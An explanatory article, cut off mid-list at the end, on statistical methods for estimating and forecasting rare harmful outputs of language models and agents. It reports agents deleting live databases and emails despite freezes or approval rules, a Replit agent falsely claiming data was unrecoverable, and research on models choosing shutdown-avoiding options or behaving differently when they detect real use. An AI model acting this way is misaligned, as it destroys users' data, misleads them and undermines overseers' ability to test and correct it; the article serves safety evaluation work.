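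The worst of 25 estimates will look bad partly by luck, so the researchers checked by drawing fresh answers from the original models. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 answers to each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and 61% in their worst rewording. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%. Luck can't explain gaps that large, but some of the rewordings changed the request itself. One left out the user's admission that they wanted to trick a shop, which makes the request milder and a helpful answer less clearly wrong.

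Real users word the same request in many ways, and a single wording can cause most of the harmful answers. If 24 wordings each have a 1 in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, a 25th has a 19% chance, and people use all 25 equally often, then about 1 answer in 130 is harmful. A tester who measured only one of the 24 would underestimate the overall rate by a factor of more than 7,000, however many answers they collected.

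### Estimating the probability with fewer answers

Estimating a small probability by counting harmful answers requires many answers. If the probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 500 answers has a 95% chance of containing none, and an estimate with a typical error of 10% takes about a million answers. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed by using importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, then correct the estimate for the alteration.

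Let p(x | c) be the probability that the original model gives answer x to query c, and let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The elicitation probability Q is the total probability of all the harmful answers:

Q = Σ p(x | c) h(x)

The altered model, called the proposal, gives answer x with probability q(x | c). Multiplying and dividing each term by q changes nothing:

Q = Σ q(x | c) × [p(x | c) / q(x | c)] × h(x)

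The right-hand side is now an average over answers from the proposal. So one can draw k answers x₁, …, xₖ from the proposal and calculate

Q̂ = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c)

The likelihood ratio, p/q, gives a harmful answer less weight the more the proposal over-produces it. Suppose only one text is harmful, and the original model produces it 1 time in 10,000 and the proposal 1 time in 5. Each time it appears, it gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. In 500 draws from the proposal it appears about 100 times, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate.

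The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it equals Q on average. The proposal draws answer x with probability q and the formula weights it by p/q, so q cancels and leaves that answer's contribution to the true total. The proposal must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can, or the estimate will be too low on average.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one attempt. Its variance is

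Var(Q̂) = (1/k) × [Σ p(x | c)² h(x) / q(x | c) − Q²]

which becomes large if the proposal seldom produces a harmful answer that the original produces more often. Suppose now that there are two harmful texts, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000 under the original model. The proposal produces the first 1 time in 5 but the second only 1 time in 100,000. In 500 draws, there is a 99.5% chance that the second text never appears, and the estimate comes out at about half the true value. In the other 0.5% of attempts, the second text arrives with a weight of 5, and the estimate is about 100 times too high. These errors average out exactly, but a tester who runs the procedure once will almost certainly get an answer that is too low, with nothing in the sample to suggest a problem.

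Angell and colleagues build the proposal by comparing the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finding the direction in which the two differ, and partly removing it while the model generates its answer. This makes refusals less likely. Removing more of the direction produces more harmful answers, but they become less like those the original model would give, which raises the variance. The ideal proposal would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model does. Nobody can sample from it directly, so the researchers use 10% of the requests to search for the settings that come closest.

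Long answers make the weights harder to control because the likelihood ratio is a product over tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 2% on each of 300 tokens, always in the same direction, the ratio changes by a factor of about 380. One remedy is to generate only the first part of an answer with the altered model and the rest with the original. The second part then has no effect on the weight, because the two probabilities are identical for every token in it.

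With this method, 500 to 1,000 answers gave estimates that generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers, a 10- to 20-fold reduction. The reduction is much smaller than in the example with one harmful text, where 500 draws replace 1.25 million, because real harmful answers vary in wording and therefore in weight. The comparison also left out every request for which the 10,000 ordinary answers contained nothing harmful, so it provides little evidence about the very rarest outputs. One published estimate is 5 in a trillion, but it seems safer to read this as "too rare to measure here", since the proposal may have missed the original model's most likely way of failing.

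The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on a closed commercial model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model instead of building a second one, and periodically move the sampling budget to half-written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), a program proposes edits to a finished answer one at a time and accepts or rejects each one.

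### When the rare output is an action

A software agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line. The software runs each command the model writes and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next command. A command that the model writes only rarely can therefore delete a database before anyone reads the command.

In the best-known case, from July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose product lets people create software by describing it. According to SaaStr, the business community Lemkin founded, the agent deleted a live database of 1,206 executives and about as many companies after nine days of work. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters, but the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and Replit's system did not enforce it. SaaStr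 also had not realised that the app used a single database for both testing and live data.

The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, which was false. Lemkin recovered it, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's statement. The false statement could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, because someone who believed it would have stopped looking for a way to restore the data. The agent also said it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty, but that explanation is also generated text and is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

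Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable. The company announced separate databases for testing and live use, easier restoration, and a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything.

*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes an accident during routine work on 26 February 2026. Grigorev was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing everything it manages. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he put the new site in the same setup as an existing platform for online courses, although Claude had advised him to keep them separate.

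Grigorev's Terraform state file was on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and began creating duplicates. Grigorev noticed, stopped the process and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates. He also copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that Claude could compare the two. He didn't notice that Claude unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Claude then proposed using Terraform's "destroy" command, on the grounds that this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates individually. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it run.

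The command deleted the platform's database, network and automatic backups, along with two and a half years of students' work. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see, and restored it 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which by itself only produced duplicates. The deletion also required the old state file to come back and Grigorev to approve a command he thought he understood. He blames himself for relying too much on the agent, and now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

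It isn't clear that either deletion was a rare output for the same input, because each account describes a single run. Once the old state file was in place, Claude might have proposed "destroy" in 1 run out of 1,000 or in nearly every run. If it was nearly every run, only the situation was unusual. Finding out would require restarting the agent many times from the same point, in a copy of the system where it could do no damage.

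Collections of incidents don't provide a rate either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 207 reports of agents harming files, including deliberate exploits, but nobody knows how many agent sessions produced those reports. Overwriting accounted for 44%, deletion for 39% and leaked secrets for 17%. In 42% of the reports, the harm extended outside the project the agent was working on. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) found that harmless requests to tidy up can lead agents to delete far too much, which resembles Grigorev's case, but the study looked for requests that cause harm, so it doesn't provide a rate either.

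### How long tasks multiply small error rates

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish one task, and the risk of an error grows with each step, as it does with each answer in a long conversation. If every step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all N steps are correct is p^N. Turning this around gives the length of task at which an agent gets everything right with probability s:

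H = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Longest task with at least a 50% chance of no error | Longest task with at least a 99% chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 68 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 692 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step matter more than they seem to, since raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times as long. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the agent never corrects its mistakes, but the paper found that neither holds in practice.

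Measured success rates can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of increasing length. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks but only 22% of tasks four times as long, where the formula predicts 33%. The researchers take such gaps as a sign that agents persist in their errors. Yet the ten models together averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, above the roughly 34% that would be expected if errors were independent.

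Harmful outputs may be occasional partly because errors cluster. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites repeated runs in which a tool call that departed from the usual path was associated with a 22.7-percentage-point rise in the chance that the next call would also depart from it. Suppose that 1% of all steps are wrong and each run has 100 steps. If the errors are independent, only about 37% of runs have none. If they all fall in 5% of the runs, at 20 errors each, the other 95% have none. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that runs tend to either go well or go badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which. A user who has seen 20 good runs in a row may therefore have learned very little about the bad ones.

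Agents can also lose their safety instructions during long tasks. When the record of a task becomes too long, many agents replace it with a summary. *The Horizon Gap* warns that a summary written to preserve what the task needs may leave out a safety rule that hasn't come up yet. This may already have happened in a case described in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), in which an agent called OpenClaw deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta. She believes the agent's summary had left out her instruction to wait for approval.

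The formula is too pessimistic about errors that an agent can notice and fix, such as a failed test, but not about errors that cannot be undone. If each step has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an irreversible error, a 500-step task has a 0.5% chance of including one, and a company that runs 1,000 of these tasks a day should expect about five such errors a day.

### Whether it helps to ask again

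A sceptic could argue that a rare harmful output matters little, because a user who gets a bad answer can ask again and a user who wants harmful material can find it elsewhere. The second point is often right. For example, StrongREJECT includes requests for help with fake reviews and threatening letters, which most people can write without a chatbot, let alone one that refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000.

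The ability to ask again increases the danger when the material is hard to find or put together, such as detailed help with a biological weapon. If each request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, a person who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one, unless the company notices and stops them. If they happen on a wording that raises the probability to 19%, they need about five attempts on average. They would still have to recognise a correct answer among the wrong ones, which may be difficult for a novice.

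People who ask in good faith benefit from a second try only if they suspect that the first answer was wrong. They will notice garbled or absurd answers, and probably most wrong answers about subjects they know well, but not plausible mistakes. Angell and colleagues also tested harmless but leading questions, including one about the mating habits of an octopus that supposedly lives in trees. Llama-3.1-8B answered once that it could find no reliable information, and another time gave the animal a Latin name and a home in the Indo-Pacific. Anyone who saw both answers would be suspicious, but most people ask once. If 100,000 people a day ask about the dose of a painkiller, and 1 answer in 10,000 is dangerous, ten people a day get a dangerous answer and have no particular reason to check it. A better answer on the second try may also come too late for someone in a suicidal crisis.

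For agents, the equivalent of asking again is undoing the action, and whether that is possible depends on the system around the agent. In April 2026, an agent working on a routine task for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database with one command to its cloud provider, Railway. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote the following day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the newest usable backup was three months old and that customers were arriving to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the company later recovered the data. Railway's website had always allowed 48 hours to reverse such a deletion, but the interface that the agent used carried it out at once. Railway has since added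 the same delay there, so a customer could now reverse an identical command. A delay of this kind doesn't help with a leaked password, because changing the password can't take back anything that someone has already used it to read.

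## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

An agent that makes an irreversible error once in every 100,000 steps has a 99% chance of completing a 1,000-step test without making one. An error-free test is still evidence about the error rate, and the strength of that evidence is simple to calculate.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose that a system fails on each trial with probability q, and that the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − q)^n. The usual upper bound on q is the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

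(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After a thousand clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 300,000 failures a day on a service with 100 million daily requests. To exclude a rate of 1 in 10 million, a tester needs about 30 million clean tests. If one of the n tests fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

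The true rate can be anywhere below the bound, including zero. The bound does not mean that there is a 95% chance of the true rate being lower, because that chance also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use, that the tester recognises every failure, and that the trials are independent. A thousand rewordings of ten questions may provide little more evidence than the original ten.

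Testing a rare class of inputs separately takes far fewer tests than waiting for it to turn up in randomly sampled traffic. Suppose a class makes up 0.1% of traffic, and the system passes 1,000 tests drawn only from that class. We can then be 95% confident that its failure rate there is at most about 0.3%, so the class contributes at most about 3 failures per million requests. Random sampling would need about a million requests to get 1,000 from the class. However, testers can only test a class separately if somebody has thought of it.

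Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applies the same calculation to automated cars, using the formula C = 1 − R^n, where C is the confidence level, R is the probability of driving a mile without a failure, and n is the number of miles driven. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars have a death rate no higher than this, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which is also the result of dividing 3 by 1.09 per 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

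That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. A lower death rate would take even more miles to estimate with the same precision.

Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015. Waymo, which grew out of it, had passed 170 million driverless miles by May 2026, so fleets are approaching the distances that Kalra and Paddock thought out of reach. But those miles came from many versions of the software, and each update weakens the case for counting earlier miles as trials of the current system. Showing that a system causes fewer than 77 injuries per 100 million miles takes only about 4 million miles in the best case.

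### Forecasting the worst query

A pass-or-fail count doesn't show how close a system came to failing. If a model refuses 1,000 harmful requests, the count is the same whether the riskiest request had a 1 in 10 chance of getting a harmful answer or a 1 in 10 billion chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast what will happen with many more requests. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic.

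Their method has five steps:

1. Draw m test queries from the population that the model will face in use, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A higher p gives a higher score, and the two logarithms spread out probabilities that are all close to zero.
3. Keep the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the top score estimates the level that 1 query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth estimates the level that 1 in 100 reaches.
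4. Fit a straight line to those ten points, plotting the score against log n, where 1 query in n reaches that score.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, read off the score, and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The reason for using a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types of distribution. If it is the type called a Gumbel distribution, then far enough into the tail

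log(1/n) = aψ + b

for some constants a and b, so ψ rises in a straight line with log n. Jones and colleagues have only a loose argument for expecting this type. In training, the logarithm of a language model's loss tends to fall in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises. The loss on a text is −log p, and picking the worst of more and more queries is a bit like optimising for longer. This is an analogy, so the case for the method rests on how well it forecasts.

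Suppose that the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the worst of 1,000 has 1%. A line through those two points gives the last two rows of the table.

| Number of queries | −log p for the worst query | Score ψ | Worst query's elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | −0.72 | 13% |

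Each tenfold increase in queries cuts −log p by a third. Assuming instead that p keeps rising tenfold would give predictions of 10% and then 100%. If the 13% forecast is right, the worst of 100,000 queries would take about eight attempts on average to produce a harmful answer, although no query in the test had more than a 1% chance of producing one.

The same line gives two other forecasts. One is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The other is the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one bad answer if each of n queries gets one answer:

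1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous, because small risks add up over many queries.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests involving 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries about each. In most tests, the researchers measured the probability that the tested model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which they could compute in a single pass through the model instead of sampling thousands of answers. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions.

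On average, the forecasts missed the true worst-query probability by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. It does worse because it extrapolates from how the model handles typical queries.

A factor of 50 is a large error, but 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. So the method usually gives a fair idea of the risk but is sometimes badly wrong, and the forecasts have no error bars to show which ones are reliable. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the method's average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude, but hardly changed the baseline's.

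The direction of the error also matters for safety, because a developer who underestimates the risk could release a dangerous model. The line underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. The baseline's errors grew when the researchers forecast how many queries would exceed a threshold, averaging 3.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.8 for the line.

A model can give the same instructions in many different words, so looking for one particular sentence misses other versions. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and counted those that contained a key term. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The error may be smaller partly because the probabilities were higher, which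 leaves less room for a forecast to be wrong by orders of magnitude.

The method also applies to inputs that were not written to cause harm. Claude generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The researchers then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option would, for example, increase its power or keep it from being shut down. They forecast the highest probability that the model would choose that option, with an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. But when no test prompt had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the error was 14 points for the method and 18 for the baseline.

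Measuring p by sampling takes a lot of computation, since 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries means 100,000 answers. A developer could generate fewer by stopping early on queries that clearly won't reach the top ten, or by using importance sampling, as Angell and colleagues did for single queries.

The longest forecasts covered roughly 1,000 times as many queries as the test. A commercial chatbot may receive a million times as many. Jones and colleagues think their extrapolation would hold at that scale, but checking it would require billions of queries. They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Attackers break that assumption when they change their queries in response to the model, and so do ordinary users when they find new uses for it.

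### Where the line goes wrong

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) derives the sources of the errors mathematically. Part of the error is chance, because with only ten scores the line would be somewhat wrong even if the tail were perfectly straight. With the usual way of assigning ranks to the scores, this chance error tends to make the forecast too high, which fits the finding that Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time.

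The tail may also be curved. The forecast will be too low if scores rise faster than a straight line as queries get rarer, and too high if they rise more slowly. A larger test can help because the line then starts closer to the rare queries being forecast.

The most serious error arises when the test set contains no examples of a dangerous kind of query. Suppose 1 query in 5,000 uses an unusual trick that works well on the model. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing none of them, while 100,000 real queries contain about 20. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores describe only the other queries, even if those scores fall neatly on a line. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a better forecasting method can't fix this if the model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on the rare ones.

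They also used real prompts. They took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and scored each by the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. An offensive first word is a mild failure, but the result is a reason not to rely on the 34% figure for other kinds of query.

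### Estimating a probability over all inputs

A developer may want to know the probability that an input drawn at random from some population will trigger a failure, without first measuring thousands of individual queries. Wu and Hilton call this low probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). In their version, the model always picks its most probable next token, so all the randomness comes from the choice of input.

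One study tested estimation methods on very small language models, with one, two or four layers, and eight artificial populations of inputs, such as random strings of Python code or Spanish tokens. A "failure" meant that the model chose one specified token next. The researchers found the true probability of each token by running about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model, and kept as targets those with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could then use only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the targets even once.

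Two of the methods search for inputs that trigger the target. One adjusts the probability of each input token according to how much it tends to push the model towards the target. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. Both then apply to inputs the same likelihood-ratio correction that importance sampling over answers applies to answers.

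The other approach extrapolates from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, without finding any input that triggers the failure. The more successful version records the activations just before the model chooses a token, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This produces about 4.3 billion artificial records from 65,536 real ones, and the estimate is the share of the artificial records that would make the model choose the target token. The calculation requires the two parts to be independent, but the splitting only ensures that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

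The search methods gave better estimates than the extrapolation methods, though the better extrapolation method also beat ordinary sampling. The simpler one, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the leading token's, was barely better than always guessing the same number. Among the search methods, adjusting tokens separately worked better in the smaller models, while the random walk worked better in the larger ones, presumably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

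Wu and Hilton still see a reason to work on extrapolation, because it might work where searching for inputs fails. Finding an input that makes a cryptographic hash function produce a chosen output is practically impossible, but the probability that a random input will do so is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. They worry about a model that behaves well in training but could misbehave when it detects signs of real use, since a search might never produce those signs. It is not known whether activations on ordinary inputs would reveal such a model, and their experiments can't settle this because they cover only single tokens in tiny models, with input tokens drawn independently.

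### How to score an estimate of zero

The comparison between searching and extrapolating depends on how one scores the errors. Let P be the true probability and E the estimate. Wu and Hilton used the loss

P/E − ln(P/E) − 1

which is zero for a perfect estimate. Underestimating by a factor of 10 costs 6.7, while overestimating by a factor of 10 costs only 1.4. An estimate of zero costs infinitely much, and search methods produce one whenever they find no triggering input. Wu and Hilton avoided this by fitting a correction to each method's estimates before scoring them. To fit the correction, they used the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

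*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, from July 2026, repeats the comparison without the correction. It replaces the loss with

∫ (t − P) / (t + ε)^α dt, taken from P to E

where the small number ε keeps the cost of a zero estimate finite, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. At about α = 1.5 the two cost roughly the same, and with α = 2 and ε = 0 the formula becomes Wu and Hilton's loss.

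The paper also introduces a method that moves step by step through possible activations towards those that would produce the target. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, it did better than all the earlier methods in the one-layer and four-layer models, and tied with the better of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods in the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, that extrapolation method did better than the new one. It tends to overestimate, particularly for the rarest targets, so it seldom incurs the heavier penalty. The search methods often gave an estimate of zero.

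Before choosing an estimator, a developer has to decide whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate the failure rate. For a failure that could kill people, a method that overestimates is probably safer, as long as it still distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones. An estimate of zero from a search should count as no stronger evidence of safety than a test with no failures, because the search may have missed the inputs that cause the failure.

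### Building a rare event out of likelier ones

The step-by-step method belongs to a family called sequential Monte Carlo. Instead of waiting for an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, these methods look for an event with a probability of 1 in 10, then for a more extreme one that happens in 1 of 10 of those cases, and so on. For nested events F₁, F₂ and F₃, each a special case of the one before,

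P(F₃) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₂)

Each factor on the right-hand side can be large enough to estimate from a modest sample. The approach requires a failure that comes in degrees, because it relies on measuring how close each input comes to causing that failure.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this to commercial models with a method called RARETRAP, which needs only the ability to send prompts and read the responses. The paper measures two behaviors that waste computing power: extremely long responses, usually at least 20,000 tokens, and almost endless repetition.

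RARETRAP first sends 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest responses. The shortest of those 100 responses sets the first length threshold. The method then makes small random changes to the 100 prompts to produce 900 more. If a changed prompt's response is shorter than the threshold, the method keeps the prompt it started from instead. All 1,000 prompts at this second level therefore meet the first threshold, and the shortest response among their top 100 sets the next one.

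With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, a tenth of the first responses reached 878 tokens. A tenth of the responses at the next level reached 1,719, and a tenth at the level after that reached 8,118. At the last level, about 33.5% reached 20,000. The estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about 1 prompt in 3,000. The whole procedure took 3,700 evaluations. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one such response on average, which is too few for a useful estimate.

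The estimate for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting was much higher, at 1.3%. In nearly all of these failures, hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance, and the user would have received no text. Both commercial models sampled their responses at random, so these figures combine rare inputs with rare outputs. On the same population of prompts, the estimates for ten open models, which always picked the most probable token, ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning.

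### Why these are not deployment rates

The 1 in 3,000 figure is the chance of a 20,000-token response to a prompt generated by RARETRAP, not the share of Claude's users who will get one. RARETRAP needs the probability of each prompt, so it generates the prompts itself. It draws 200 random numbers, converts them into 40 points in the space where a small "surrogate" model represents its tokens, and picks the token nearest each point. The resulting prompts look nothing like ordinary traffic. Claude's provider blocked 73% of the initial prompts with a safety filter.

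The choice of surrogate also changes the estimate. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated probability of an extremely long response was 54.5% when the model served as its own surrogate and 0.93% when the surrogate was a small Qwen model. Neither figure is the model's true failure rate, because each describes a different population of prompts. Eshra and colleagues describe their results as controlled reference measures, not as estimates of prevalence in deployment.

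A reference measure can still be useful even if its prompts don't resemble real use, because a developer can hold the distribution of prompts fixed and compare two models, or the same model before and after a repair. But the model that does better on strings of unrelated tokens may not do better with customers. OpenAI's deployment simulation uses realistic conversations, but it can't measure the rarest failures.

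There is some evidence that RARETRAP's estimates are accurate. In four cases where the failure was common enough to measure directly, the average of five runs fell within the 95% range from ordinary sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the probabilities covered by that check. Tied scores can bias the estimates, for example when many responses have exactly the same length.

The method would be harder to use for failures that don't come in degrees. A response of 8,000 tokens is plausibly partway to 20,000, but a refusal gives little indication of how close the model was to explaining how to make a weapon. The elicitation probability could serve as the score, but it would need a separate estimate for every prompt.

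### Training a model to fail more predictably

All of these methods leave the model unchanged. Schwarzer and Niekum (May 2026) instead change the model until the straight-line forecast works. They prefer forecasting to provoking failures because deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous, even in a test.

During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set. They fit Jones and colleagues' line to the ten highest test scores, compare it with the highest deployment scores, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error. Training could reduce this error by making the model more dangerous, for example by raising its test scores to match a few terrible deployment scores. In one experiment with a fixed split and no protection against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the worst probability of failure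 rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version therefore lets each score influence training only in the direction that lowers that score.

In the main language-model experiment, a small Qwen model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were much stronger attacks than the rest, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, but a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On new passwords, the training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, or the typical error by a factor of about 8. Training the model only to reveal the password less often reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6, as did correcting the forecasts without changing the model. Both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude.

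It is unclear why anyone would need a forecast for a model that has become so safe. Its low leak probability holds for the kinds of attack used in training but is weak evidence about attacks nobody has tried. The improved forecasts have the same limit, since Schwarzer and Niekum tested them only on new examples of familiar kinds. Their method seems most useful when a developer wants reliable forecasts from small tests without changing the model much. A gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, where 33 of 40 held-out sets improved.

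The results were less clear in a simulated grid, where a program had to reach a goal without stepping on traps. The new training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. The new method did better only after the researchers added a statistical correction to both, which raised the factors to 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

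Training against a risk score can also make the score less reliable. The score in the password game measured only whether the reply began with the password, so the model could have learned to reveal it a few words later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from versions with 4 billion parameters. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model in none. A developer would need a similar check, using a measure kept out of training, for every behaviour trained against in this way. The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters.

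The table compares what the methods require and the range in which researchers have tried them.

| Method | What it assumes | Access it needs | What it can resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting failures | Independent trials that resemble real use | Answers only | Failure rates down to about 3/n after n clean trials |
| Line through the ten highest scores | A straight tail, and a test that contains every important kind of query | Token probabilities, or many answers to each query | The worst query among up to about 1,000 times as many as in the test, often within a factor of 10 |
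| Searching for triggering inputs | A known distribution of inputs, and a search that reaches the important failures | The model's internals | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion in tiny models, with frequent estimates of zero |
| Extrapolating from activations | Independent parts, or a fitted distribution that is accurate in the tail | The model's internals | The same range in tiny models, where one method overestimates the rarest events |
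| RARETRAP | A failure that comes in degrees, and an artificial population of prompts | Prompts and responses only | About 1 in 4,000 with 3,700 evaluations, though direct checks cover only more common failures |
| Training for predictable failures | Future inputs of the same kinds as in training | The ability to retrain the model | The worst case among 8 to 20 times as many inputs as in the test |

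## Finding failing inputs before release

A forecast can badly underestimate risk if the test contains no examples of a dangerous kind of input, so developers also need ways to find such inputs. Methods that are good at finding failures are usually bad at estimating how often those failures happen, and vice versa.

Suppose a company pays testers to break its chatbot, and they get 40 dangerous answers in 5,000 attempts. A single dangerous answer proves that the failure exists, however hard it was to find. But the 0.8% success rate depends on the testers' skill and on what they tried, so it is almost no guide to how often ordinary users will get dangerous answers. If the company instead replays 100,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds 40 dangerous answers, it can expect roughly 40 per 100,000 in similar traffic. However, the sample will probably miss any kind of conversation that occurs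 only once in a million.

A company can combine the two approaches. Once testers have found a class of input that causes failures, the company can count how common the class is in traffic and test it separately to measure how often the chatbot fails. If 1 conversation in 50,000 belongs to the class and the chatbot fails on 20% of those, this failure occurs about once in 250,000 conversations.

### Replaying real conversations

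The best-documented form of representative sampling is deployment simulation, the subject of OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message (the "prefix") and discard the rest.
2. Have the candidate model, the one awaiting release, write the next answer.
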